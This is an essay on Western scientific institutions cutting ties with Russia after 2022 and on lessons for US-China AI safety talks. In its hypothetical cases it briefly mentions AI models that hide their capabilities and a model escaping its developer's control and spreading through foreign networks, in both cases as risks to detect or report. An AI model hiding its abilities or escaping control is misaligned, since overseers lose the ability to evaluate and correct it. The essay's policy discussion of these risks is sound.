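### The turn to China and to facilities at home

Russian universities have signed many agreements with Chinese partners since 2022. Orlova counts more than 80 agreements on joint projects at Moscow State University alone. Skoltech, which received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022, had more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres by 2026. About 66,000 Chinese citizens study in Russia, and about 22,000 Russians study in China.

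The share of Russian papers with a Chinese co-author rose only slightly, from 7.1 per cent in 2021 to 7.4 per cent in 2023, according to Clarivate figures in Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*. China became Russia's leading partner in 2023 mainly because collaboration with other countries declined. Zhang and colleagues cite Clarivate figures showing that the American share dropped from 10.1 to 6.7 per cent and the German share from 10 to 5.4 per cent. Since Russia's total output also fell, the number of papers with Chinese co-authors probably did too.

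Orlova gives a much higher figure for China, 22 per cent against Clarivate's 7.4 per cent, but hers is apparently a share of papers with foreign co-authors, while Clarivate's is a share of all papers. If about 40 per cent of Russian papers have a foreign co-author, Clarivate's figure is equivalent to about 18 per cent of those papers, which is closer to Orlova's.

Lovakov found no significant increase in Russian scientists emigrating to China. China seems to have offered an alternative in some fields, such as permafrost research, without making up for the overall loss of Western partners. While a German institute suspended its funding for a Siberian research station, the Chinese Academy of Sciences continued its own permafrost work with Russia, according to Zhang and colleagues.

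Russia's own facilities are a poor substitute for CERN. Glazov told Physics Today that Russian physicists could do local experiments but that these were "less interesting" than those at the Large Hadron Collider. A Russian physicist who had worked at CERN told The Insider that the break meant the "destruction" of experimental high-energy physics in Russia. Another, quoted by Meduza, saw no prospects in Russia for young people in the field. These last two were anonymous and had just lost access to CERN or were about to, so they may have overstated the damage, but they were also in a good position to judge it.

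### Whether the break put pressure on the Russian state

Whether or not it was meant to, the break could have put pressure on the Russian state by depriving it of something it needed, or by leading scientists and officials to press for an end to the war.

The war's continuation does not show that the break had no effect, because a small effect would be hard to detect among those of the fighting, the economic sanctions and Western arms deliveries. Ruling out an effect would require knowing how Russian leaders made their decisions, or having a comparable case in which the laboratories did not withdraw, and neither is available. In a petition summarised by Albrecht and colleagues, the Science4Peace Forum claims flatly that the measures "do not put pressure on the Russian government". That may well be right, but the petition's supporters could not have known it in the first weeks of the war.

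Statements by Russian leaders are weak evidence about whether the break hurt Russian science, because officials under sanctions would be likely to play down its effects either way. Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, called the return of physicists from CERN a "gift", though most of those affected had never left Russia. Putin told a quantum technology conference that a scientific "de facto blockade" had failed.

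The state's actions are more informative. A government that badly missed its Western partners would probably try to win them back, or at least make it easier for them to return. Russia has mostly done the opposite. It has banned foreign academic organisations and given its security service a veto over some research with foreigners. Since February 2026 it has also required scientists to notify the authorities when they send certain genetic data abroad for publication. But it has kept its seat at the ITER fusion project and continued to fund JINR, so it evidently still values some international science. It doesn't seem to value the rest enough to make concessions for it. This is evidence that the break gave the West little leverage, but it doesn't prove there was none.

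The second route, through the scientists themselves, was largely closed. Thousands had signed the open letter against the war within weeks of the invasion, long before CERN ended its agreements. Orlova reports that security officers are still pressing signatories to withdraw their names, threatening them with dismissal and prosecution, and that at least 40 scientists are in detention. Losing access to CERN gave scientists another reason to resent the war but did not make it safer to oppose. Glazov feared that isolation might even push opponents of the war towards the government.

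It is also hard to tell whether the break weakened research that the Russian military uses. Orlova concludes that isolation did not weaken the natural sciences and technology, because the state gave them priority and China made up for part of the loss. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in papers, the emigration of physicists and mathematicians, and Ding's finding that nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science declined among those who stayed. But published papers are a poor measure of military strength, because scientists working on weapons publish little. If a materials scientist stopped publishing to join a missile project, the databases would show only a decline in Russian science.

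Glazov and other critics of the break worry about this kind of move. But Glazov did not mention anyone who had made it, and there is no public data on how many former CERN physicists now do military work.

There is better evidence that the state is steering students in that direction. Orlova reports that the Russian government now sets quotas of free university places in engineering fields linked to the arms industry, and limits paid places in the humanities and social sciences. The arms industry needs these engineers because of the war, and would have needed them even if CERN had kept its agreements.

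## The reasons for and against cutting institutional ties

Western institutions often gave several reasons for the break in the same statement. On 25 March 2022, CERN condemned the Russian institutes that had backed the invasion and also described its measures as solidarity with the Ukrainian people (CERN, 2022). Unlike support for the war, solidarity is a reason to cut off every institution in Russia, including those that had not backed the invasion.

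Five arguments for cutting ties recur in the debate: Russian institutions had endorsed the war, cooperation could help the Russian military, nobody could ask Ukrainian scientists to work alongside the aggressor's institutions, cutting ties would put pressure on the Russian state, and keeping them would make it look respectable.

### Endorsing the war

The European University Association (EUA) applied this ground to each university separately, suspending only the 14 Russian members whose leaders had backed the rectors' statement, until they were "once again compliant with European values". It advised its members to decide case by case on other ties with Russia. UNICA, a network of universities in European capitals, suspended its three Russian members for the same reason and set the same condition for their return (UNICA, 2022).

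One argument for cutting ties with a university is that it is responsible for what its rector signs in its name. If the rector declares that the university's duty is to support the army, foreign partners are entitled to believe it. A university cut off for this reason can also seek to restore ties by disowning the statement.

But the rectors may not have signed freely. Kurt Deketelaere, who headed the League of European Research Universities, doubted that anyone had consulted a single rector about the text, according to Science|Business' *European University Association suspends Russian members over pro-war statement* (2022). Russia's new law against "fake news" about the army carried a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. Alexander Nozik, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, suspected that somebody had written the statement for the rectors and they were too afraid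 to object. Rectors who wrote their own statements took different positions. Nozik's rector urged colleagues not to comment on politics, while the rector of St Petersburg's polytechnic university blamed the West for the war.

Defenders of the suspensions can reply that even if duress excuses a rector for signing, partners still have reason for concern. If the government can make a university sign anything, partners can put little trust in the university's promise that a project is purely civilian. But this reasoning applies equally to universities that never signed, so it is a case against nearly all of the institutions, not just particular ones.

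### Helping the military

Tetiana Hryn'ova, the Ukrainian physicist at ATLAS, has made this case in most detail, mainly against the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna and its ties to local arms makers. More generally, she argues that Soviet research institutes, unlike many Western ones, often had their own manufacturing capacity and kept it after 1991, so they can produce specialised equipment as well as study it. Modern weapons also need highly skilled people to design and maintain them, and Hryn'ova argues that unskilled workers cannot do this work. On this view, the main danger is that people will pass on skills, rather than secrets, that help make weapons. An engineer who learns to build radiation-resistant electronics for a detector, for example, could later teach the same skills to students who go to work at a missile plant.

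Critics of the break answer that basic physics has no military use. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, as Ali and colleagues point out, so Russia can read them with or without an agreement. Sasha Glazov, the Hamburg physicist from Dubna, sees minimal risk of sharing dual-use technology, because Russian scientists who work on military projects do not publish in open-access journals. These are good answers to a worry about secret results, but they are weaker against Hryn'ova's argument about skills, since nobody learns to build a detector from papers on the Higgs boson.

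The critics also argue that the break itself could help the Russian military. Altmann and colleagues write that frustrated scientists may now be motivated to do military research, and the theorist John Ellis asks whether some would work on weapons for Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that their field is harmless. Expelling particle physicists can give the Russian army significant help only if they have skills that arms makers want, and in that case training them at CERN also carries some risk.

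### Working beside the aggressor's institutions

Ukrainian physicists had pressed for the break from the start. The CERN Council's first decision fell short of an initial suggestion to ban Russian scientists from the site outright, according to Live Science's *CERN halts future collaboration with Russia*. The Council and the German science organisations both gave solidarity as their reason. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina (2022), called the German freeze unprecedented and described it as solidarity with partners in Eastern Europe who feared further Russian attacks.

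Two reasons for cutting ties apply whether or not doing so shortens the war. First, members of a large physics experiment sit on the same boards, run the detector together and sign the same papers. If ties had continued, a Ukrainian physicist would have had to do all this with institutes whose leaders had praised the army that was shelling her home town. Second, Ukraine was an associate member of CERN and Russia had never been one, so CERN arguably owed Ukraine more than it owed Russia.

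Organisers also had a practical reason to exclude Russians, because inviting both sides could lead Ukrainians to stay away. Glazov, who opposes the sanctions, reports that Ukraine boycotted, or threatened to boycott, events that allowed Russians to take part, and calls this understandable.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the sanctions "have not helped our Ukrainian colleagues". Money and jobs would have helped them more directly, but CERN could offer those and still break with Russia. The critics' better example is SESAME, an X-ray source in Jordan modelled on CERN, whose council includes delegates from Iran, Israel and Palestine. It suggests that Ukrainians and Russians could share a laboratory too. One answer is that SESAME's members knew who the others would be when they joined, while Ukrainian physicists had joined CERN before the full-scale invasion.

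Ukrainians and Russians both stayed in the Belle II experiment in Japan after the invasion, once its papers no longer named anyone's institute. At least some Ukrainian physicists could apparently accept Russian colleagues as long as they did not have to appear in print beside Russian institutions.

### Putting pressure on the state

Governments were the main ones to give this reason. The German research ministry wanted to isolate the Russian government. Joybrato Mukherjee, the president of the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), argued in a March 2022 article that in such a war, German science policy abroad "must be in line with the overall strategy" of the German government and the EU. He thought science had to be willing to bear the consequences. The historian of science Sonja Brentjes quotes his article in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues.

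In Mukherjee's view, cutting scientific ties is one part of a package that also covers trade, finance and travel. The parts are supposed to work together, and every exception might suggest to Moscow that its opponents' resolve is weakening. An anonymous Russian scientist in the same collection asks whether anyone really believes that "kicking a few hundred civilians out of DESY and CERN" would stop the confrontation. Probably nobody does, but Mukherjee's position doesn't depend on scientific cuts achieving that by themselves.

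The package argument has a different weakness, which is that it can justify any cut, however much it harms the West, because nobody can measure what each part adds. So far there is little evidence that cutting scientific ties added much. Pressure also works best when the other side knows what it must do to end it, and the critics complain that nobody set clear rules for lifting the sanctions. The closest the CERN Council came was CERN's promise in June 2022 to take any further decision "in the light of developments of the situation in Ukraine".

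Brentjes objects for another reason. She thinks science organisations that follow the government of the day give up the freedom that Germany's constitution guarantees them, and that some did not follow the government during the Cold War.

### Making the state look respectable

A Ukrainian scientist in Kyiv who worked with CERN said that "every crime and every injustice" by Russia's government and army would seem legitimate unless the laboratory immediately broke with Russian institutions, The Geneva Observer reports. That is an exaggeration, since few people would take a joint physics paper as approval of war crimes. But a more modest and better documented version of the argument concerns scientific publishing.

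In *Science vs Propaganda*, Plastun, Makarenko and Hryn'ova (2024) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for authors with addresses in occupied Ukrainian cities, and counted the papers that placed these cities in the Russian Federation. They removed by hand papers that came up only because a co-author worked in Russia.

For Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, the share was 97 per cent in 2022 and 99 per cent in 2023. For Donetsk, which Russia claimed to annex in September 2022, it rose from 10 to 65 per cent in one year. Two papers from 2024 placed Kherson in Russia, although Ukraine had retaken the city in 2022.

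Many of these papers appeared with Western publishers. The study's city-by-city figures for 2023 add up to 1,293 papers, about a quarter of them published by Springer Nature and its partner Pleiades. When Plastun and colleagues asked Scopus about the addresses, it replied that it does not change the data it receives. Some journals print a note saying they are neutral on territorial claims.

The Galkin physics institute in Donetsk is one of the Russian-run institutes that took over the name of a Ukrainian one. A reader who finds one of its papers may not realise that the original institute now works in Kyiv.

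The study counts addresses, so it cannot show that any reader came to accept the annexation. Authors employed by a Russian-run university in Donetsk may also have little choice about the address they give. Still, the rise for Donetsk shows that a claim most states reject can quickly become a routine entry in a database.

Ali and colleagues think it would have been enough for the experiments at CERN to state that working with an institute does not mean endorsing its government. Such a disclaimer might satisfy foreign physicists, but it might not prevent propaganda within Russia. In *Potemkin village of Russian science*, Hryn'ova (2024) cites a survey of foreign scientists on the editorial boards of English-language journals run by Russian institutes. About 71 per cent were unaware that they were on the board, did no work for it, had retired or had died. She argues that such lists help Russian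 propagandists suggest that scientists abroad approve of the institutes' conduct. JINR similarly claimed 990 partner institutions on its website, while its research plan for 2024 listed at most 883. Hryn'ova thinks the true number was probably below 726.

These findings also show the limits of cutting ties, since an institute that lists dead scientists as partners can probably list living ones without their consent. Ending CERN's agreements corrected no addresses in Scopus, whereas publishers could correct many. Plastun and colleagues want publishers and databases to check addresses and to penalise authors and organisations that spread propaganda. They praise the publisher Brill, which questioned the chief editor of a Russian journal about the war and his ties to the Russian Academy of Sciences before agreeing to keep publishing the journal.

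### The case for keeping ties

The Science4Peace Forum grew out of a protest at DESY. On 3 March 2022, scientists from DESY and CERN wrote an open letter to DESY's directors opposing the laboratory's sanctions, which went further than most. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, became the forum's main contact, and Ellis became one of its best-known supporters. They reject the arguments about military use and pressure, think the sanctions hit the wrong people, and worry about what other countries will conclude from them.

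Ellis writes that none of the Russian physicists at CERN was personally responsible for the invasion and that most opposed it, but the affiliation rule applied regardless of anyone's views. This is the critics' strongest point. Defenders of the break have mostly responded by promising to help individuals, but only a minority of those affected found new employers.

Cutting ties could also damage trust in future collaborations. Russia had helped to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and Ali and colleagues ask whether countries in Asia, Africa, South America or the Middle East will still invest in projects that might one day exclude them. Ellis thinks the CERN Council has "effectively shot in the foot" its own laboratory, and finds it hard to see how Russia could become a partner in CERN's proposed next collider.

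There is little sign so far that other countries are turning away from CERN, which has gained new members and partners since the invasion. But these commitments are small compared with Russia's part in the LHC, and it will become clear whether the break with Russia has deterred other countries only when CERN asks outsiders to help pay for its next machine. Renewing the agreements with Russia could also have damaged trust among CERN's other partners. Baltic physicists had warned that renewal could harm their own institutes' participation.

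Ellis also values CERN as a place where opponents can meet. He recalls that discussions during a visit to CERN in the 1980s helped delegates to a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev break a deadlock. He gives no details, so it is hard to say how much CERN contributed. If he is right, a meeting place can be useful at moments nobody could have planned for, and governments can easily overlook this when they consider what they would lose by cutting ties.

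The forum's own proposal could exclude Russia too. Ali and colleagues want scientific cooperation among all countries "committed to the United Nations charter", and the CERN Council based its first resolution against Russia partly on the finding that Russia had violated that charter. Russia might still qualify if UN membership is enough to show commitment.

### The comparison with Iraq

One objection is that if aggression was the reason for the break, CERN should also have acted against the United States and its allies when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Ellis notes that nobody discussed doing so, and many scientists made the same complaint to The Geneva Observer. The Council's published resolutions on Russia do not mention Iraq, but they contain two points that can serve as replies.

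One reason CERN responded differently to the invasions of Ukraine and Iraq is that its member states agreed about Ukraine, as CERN noted when it cited their votes at the UN General Assembly. They disagreed about Iraq. Britain took part in that invasion while France and Germany opposed it, so the CERN Council could hardly have reached a two-thirds majority for sanctions. This explains the difference but doesn't justify it, because imposing sanctions only when no member state is among the invaders means applying the rule only to outsiders.

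The better reply is that Ukraine, unlike Iraq, was an associate member. An organisation can reasonably owe more to its members than to non-members.

Defenders of the cuts could add that Russia, unlike the United States in Iraq, wanted to take territory. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called the invasion the first attempt since the Second World War to change borders in Europe by force. But Russia had already annexed Crimea in 2014, and CERN and JINR granted each other observer status a few months later.

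The charge of inconsistency does not show that the break with Russia was wrong, since one could equally conclude that CERN should have acted over Iraq too. But it weakens some reasons for the break more than others. The Council's statement that aggression "runs against the values for which the Organization stands" makes no exception for allies, so CERN's inaction over Iraq is a serious problem for that reason. The argument from solidarity can still hold, because it depends on who the victim is and what the institution owes them.

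Some universities have since tried to be more consistent. Altmann and colleagues report that the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has reviewed all its international partnerships under an ethical charter since December 2024. It reportedly stops projects that could have military uses when they involve partners in countries it considers problematic on human rights or international law. In 2025 these countries included Iran and Israel as well as Russia.

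### What a hot war changes

Gerson Sher, a veteran of American-Soviet scientific programmes, told Physics Today that he believes "passionately" in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy. He still accepts the break because Russia is fighting a hot war, unlike the Cold War. If Putin was talking to JINR's scientists about how they could contribute to the war effort, Sher would boycott the institute as well.

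He did not explain why a hot war matters so much, but two reasons are plausible. Scientific contact during the Cold War was meant to make war between the two sides less likely, and it cannot prevent a war that has already begun. Research can also reach the battlefield within months when an army is fighting. Neither reason fully explains why CERN kept its Soviet ties during the war in Afghanistan.

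A break is much easier to defend if ties will resume after the war, as Sher expects. Ellis is less hopeful and thinks this might have to wait for a younger generation of scientists. CERN cut off Serbia and Montenegro in the 1990s, and Serbia is now a full member state, which gives Sher's view some support. But Serbia's return took decades, and Natasa Raicevic, the physicist from Montenegro, warns that a country recovering from sanctions rebuilds its science and culture last.

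### What each ground would cut

Suppose a German university had three partners in early 2022. One was a Moscow university whose rector signed the statement, and their joint project was about medieval manuscripts. The second was a Siberian institute whose director said nothing about the war, and the German university was working with it on heat-resistant alloys. The third was a Russian-run institute in occupied Sevastopol that studied plankton.

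| Ground | Manuscripts in Moscow | Alloys in Siberia | Plankton in Sevastopol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Stop | Continue | Continue, unless its leaders backed the war |
| Military use | Continue | Stop | Probably continue |
| Solidarity | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Pressure | Stop if the state would miss it | Stop | Stop if the state would miss it |
| Respectability | Avoid public events | Continue quietly | Stop |

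The reasons for cutting ties also imply different times to restore them. A university that endorsed the invasion could withdraw its signature at any time, but the alloys would still have military uses after a peace treaty. Ties cut in solidarity with Ukraine could probably resume when the war ended, or when Ukrainian scientists were ready to work with Russian institutions again. Ties cut to put pressure on Moscow should resume when it makes the concession sought, so someone must first specify that concession. The institute in Sevastopol would remain a problem for as long as Russia occupied the city.

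### Which ground fits CERN and the German bodies

Solidarity with Ukraine best explains CERN's decision. The Council gave it as the reason, and it matches the scope of the measures. The final decision, announced in December 2023, ended all relations with Russian and Belarusian institutions, regardless of what their leaders had said or what they worked on. CERN would have assessed the institutes one by one if it had mainly been worried about their endorsement of the invasion. If its main worry had been military use, it would have looked at what each team did, and would hardly have let existing teams continue for more than two years.

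Solidarity does not explain why Ukrainian physicists had to wait until the end of November 2024, or why CERN still works with JINR. Both have more to do with the agreements' renewal dates and the two-thirds rule than with any of the five grounds. The Council also acted because it considered aggression incompatible with CERN's values, whoever the victim is. One German research organisation was blunter, writing in a statement on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, that there could be "no normal, peaceful cooperation with the institutions of the aggressor state".

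Germany's freeze on scientific cooperation was meant both to show solidarity with Ukraine and to put pressure on Russia. The Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany declared its "full solidarity" with its Ukrainian partners, but it opened its statement by supporting the federal government's action against Russia. It recommended freezing cooperation with all Russian state institutions and companies, regardless of what they had said or studied. The research ministry was more open about wanting to put pressure on Moscow, and only the ministry acted partly on military grounds, because it feared technology transfer.

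## When AI safety engagement with a rival should stop

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Both are forms of AI safety engagement: talks, joint statements or technical work with people or bodies in a rival state, intended to reduce the risks of advanced AI. If China did something comparable to the invasion of Ukraine, Western institutions would have to decide quickly which of these contacts to stop.

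### Who was talking in late 2026

The US and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September they agreed to hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House announcement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Little information about the talks is public. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

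US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less keen in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

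In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites an unnamed person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side and lists three likely topics for the talks: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI discussions. The reporting rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

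Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, so the US government was withholding technology from China while discussing the dangers of AI with Xi.

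Scientists have been meeting unofficially for longer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers, mostly from China and the West. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the participants proposed "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control. In Venice they called for incident reporting and contingency plans, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The two governments agreed on an incident channel two years later, though this doesn't show that the scientists persuaded them.

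Experts who do not formally represent their governments also hold unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, convenes some of them, according to the author note in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They are often private, so a public list would probably miss many.

### Where Russia takes part

There is no public sign of Russian institutions in the unofficial scientists' talks, but Russia does take part in several official forums. In July 2026, all 193 UN member states could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first AI forum of its kind. Ten days later, Russia was one of 29 countries that signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization,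 a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed (Xinhua, *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества*, 2026). Digital minister Maksut Shadaev signed for Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ*, 2026).

A Russian, Andrei Neznamov, also sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a scientific lead on AI governance at a research institute. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the General Assembly vote appointing its members. Its representative had "serious reservations" about Neznamov because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Ukraine objected to his affiliation, much as CERN had with physicists,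 but he, like all 40 members, serves in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Few writers, if any, have drawn lessons for AI safety talks from the break with Russian science, so the questions and verdicts that follow are inferences from the Russian case. No institution has adopted them as rules.

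### Six questions to ask before stopping

1. Is there a specific public act that triggers the decision?
2. Did this institution endorse or serve that act?
3. What passes through the link: money, capability, prestige, or information that lowers a shared risk?
4. Can the people be kept without the institution?
5. What is lost, and can it be replaced?
6. Who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and what would restore the tie?

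The invasion of Ukraine gave every institution the same date and the same reason to act. Without such an event, rivals still have frequent grievances, any of which could end a dialogue. In November 2026, Bessent complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but Washington kept talking. Organisers are less likely to break off talks over the latest quarrel if they decide in advance what kind of act would make them stop. Such an act doesn't always end cooperation, though. CERN kept its Russian ties after the annexation of Crimea, which was as specific an event as the 2022 invasion.

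The European University Association judged its Russian members one by one on their connection to the invasion, whereas CERN did not. AI talks involve bodies as different as a ministry, a company and a university department, which may have very different connections to what the state has done. A laboratory's silence is weak evidence either way, because it may disagree with the state or may not have been asked to sign anything.

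What the two sides exchange matters most for AI safety, and most institutions gave it little weight in 2022. The German research ministry's exception for nuclear safety is the closest precedent, because an AI accident, like a nuclear one, can harm people in countries that had no part in causing it. The German Research Foundation's risk recommendations give a fuller list of things to check in a research project.

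A government that joins an international forum to discuss AI accidents may find that much of the agenda concerns spreading the technology. At the UN, China's representative urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". According to Tanner and colleagues, governments responding to the consultation for the Geneva dialogue ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

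Theoretical physicists could work without their institutes more easily than experimental physicists could, and AI safety work also varies in how much it depends on institutions. Researchers who study how models deceive users can often use models that anyone can download, but those who test an unreleased model need the developer's permission and computers. Officials who send accident warnings need a government's authority.

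If a government ended AI talks, most of what it lost would be as hard to replace as the Siberian permafrost measurements. Former US officials told Chow that the talks give the US government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Satellite images and published papers would replace only part of that insight.

Unlike CERN's agreements, which renewed by default, most AI talks stop if nobody arranges the next meeting. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it could end without any government proposing to end it. Organisers who want a dialogue to survive a crisis should set the date and funding of the next meeting in advance. If they stop the talks, they should say what would make them resume.

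### Four cases after a blockade

Suppose a rival state's navy blockades a smaller neighbour's ports. The next day, the rival's technology ministry publishes a statement supporting the blockade. The blockade is a specific public act, so the first question has the same answer in all four cases below.

#### A joint statement launched at a ministry's event

A Western policy institute and a university in the rival state have written a joint statement on AI risks. They plan to launch it in two weeks at the technology ministry's annual conference, with the minister on stage.

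The ministry has endorsed the blockade, but the university has not. No money or technology changes hands. The text may help lower a shared risk, but readers could get it just as easily from a website. The event mainly adds prestige, and much of that would go to the minister. Analysts made a similar point about the 2026 summits. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that they thought Trump had gained little from three meetings while Xi had strengthened his position internationally.

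The institute can decide alone, and the launch is already on the programme, so it will go ahead unless the institute acts. The institute should withdraw from the event and offer to publish the statement elsewhere, with the researchers signing in their own names. It would lose an audience of officials, which a later meeting could partly replace. It should first ask its co-authors whether publishing would put them at risk, since they will still have to deal with the ministry afterwards. The institute could return to the conference once the blockade ended and the ministry stopped defending it.

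The conclusion would change if the ministry planned to make a commitment of its own at the conference, such as a promise to report serious AI accidents to other countries, because the event would then produce something that isn't available online. It might then be worth sending a junior representative but refusing the photograph.

#### An unofficial dialogue attended in a personal capacity

Ten researchers from each side meet twice a year in a third country to discuss how AI systems might escape human control. They attend in a personal capacity and do not publish their names. One member of the rival group works at a university whose rector has praised the blockade, and another sometimes advises the technology ministry.

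Two participants therefore have connections to institutions that endorsed the act, but neither institution runs the meeting. The talks provide information but very little prestige, because hardly anyone knows about them. The participants are partly independent of their employers, since they can speak without instructions but probably need permission to travel. If the meetings stop, both sides lose contacts that took years to make, at a time when their governments may be talking less.

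The dialogue should continue, but without a joint statement while the blockade lasts. Its organisers and funders decide whether it continues, and the main danger is that a nervous funder will not pay for the next meeting. If the dialogue continues, no formal step would be needed to restore it, but the organisers could say privately that they would resume public statements once the blockade ended.

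Organisers should stop holding AI safety meetings with a rival if the rival state begins to punish participants for what they say there. Learning that the state chooses the delegation would be less serious. The meetings would then be a semi-official channel, which can still be useful, but the organisers should stop describing them as personal.

#### Technical work with a laboratory that serves the military

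A Western safety institute is working with a large AI laboratory in the rival state on ways to detect when a model hides what it can do. The two organisations share code, test data and staff. The laboratory also makes targeting software for the navy that is enforcing the blockade.

The laboratory is directly supporting the act, whatever it has said in public. Working with it also transfers capability, and Hryn'ova's argument about transferable skills is stronger here than in physics because the same laboratory does both kinds of work. Its researchers cannot continue the collaboration as individuals, since the tests run on the laboratory's models and computers.

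The institute should stop working with the laboratory immediately. Its government might use export controls to end the work anyway. Some of the loss would be permanent, because no other partner could give access to this laboratory's models. The institute could still develop the method with a civilian partner and publish it. The laboratory might then use it, but without hands-on help. If nobody acts, the contract might run for years, so partnerships of this kind should have short terms that do not renew automatically. A peace agreement would not be enough reason to resume the partnership, because the laboratory would still be making weapons software.

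This is the easiest of the four verdicts, and it raises the question of why the institute began the project before the blockade. The verdict would be the opposite if each side had only run a published test on its own machines and told the other about dangerous results, because little capability would have passed between them and the exchange would be closer to accident reporting.

#### A channel for reporting AI accidents

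Each government has an office that can warn the other at any hour about a serious AI accident, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control and is spreading through foreign networks. The rival's office is part of the government that ordered the blockade.

Of the four, this channel raises the most serious concern about endorsement. But it mostly carries information that lowers a shared risk, and it gives the rival no money and little prestige. Friendly scientists cannot replace it, because they can pass on rumours but cannot confirm an accident on behalf of a government. It also has no good substitute if an accident in one country reaches the other within hours.

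Both governments should keep the channel and test it more often during the crisis, when each is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The channel can lapse without either government deciding to close it, for example if one side stops answering test messages. If that happened, a successful test would be enough to restore it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related point in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, which is that the two governments need to practise talking beforehand.

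Deliberate abuse of the warning channel would be a reason to stop engagement. The rival might send false alarms to distract the other side, or use a report about a weakness to attack systems that still had it. Even then, limiting what each report contains would be better than closing the channel. A warning can describe what a runaway model is doing and how to contain it without explaining how to build one.

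### Pugwash since 2022

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs exist to keep scientists, diplomats and policymakers talking about disarmament, including during wars. Pugwash was founded in 1957 on the principles of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning by leading scientists about nuclear weapons. CERN could break with Russia and still do physics, but Pugwash would give up much of its work if it refused to meet people from nuclear powers at war.

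Pugwash kept meeting after the invasion. In June 2023 it held the second of two small online roundtables on restoring US-Russian arms control. It brought 17 experts to Istanbul in April 2024 for a workshop on strategic arms, and met there again in January 2025 to discuss nuclear dangers. In the Russian Pugwash Committee's *Communication from the Pugwash Council* (2023), its governing council appealed for an end to hostilities and strict observance of international law, without limiting the appeal to one war.

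The workshops do well on the six questions. They addressed a danger to everyone, involved few people and needed no shared equipment. They closely resemble the unofficial AI dialogue described above.

A later visit to Russia is harder to defend. In October 2025 Pugwash's secretary-general, Karen Hallberg, and its president, Hussain Al-Shahristani, spent several days in Moscow and St Petersburg. They met Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, and the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, according to *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (Pugwash, 2025). They also toured the Kurchatov Institute and met its president, Mikhail Kovalchuk.

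Pugwash wants to prevent nuclear war, and a meeting with a deputy foreign minister fits that purpose. A tour of a state institute's laboratories gives the host prestige but, as far as the published account shows, provides little information about nuclear risk. Pugwash could reply that Kovalchuk has close ties to Putin and that such access requires some courtesy. That is a reasonable argument for the meeting but a weaker one for the tour.

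Hallberg went back in March 2026 to speak at a nonproliferation conference in Moscow. Pugwash (2026) published her speech, in which she called the present crisis more unstable than "the gravest Cold War confrontations". Publishing the speech is a useful safeguard because it lets outsiders judge what she told her hosts.

It is hard to say what any of these meetings achieved, because private talks leave few public traces and there is no event to point to when a war does not escalate. AI safety talks will have the same problem. Funders who demand visible results will tend to get joint statements and launch events, which are the parts of engagement most useful to a government that wants prestige.

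### What the comparison leaves out

Leaving a physics project is easier to justify than leaving safety talks. When CERN ended its agreements, it lost money and skilled people. A government that ends accident reporting with a rival also loses warnings about dangers to its own population, and the fact that the rival loses them too does little to make up for this.

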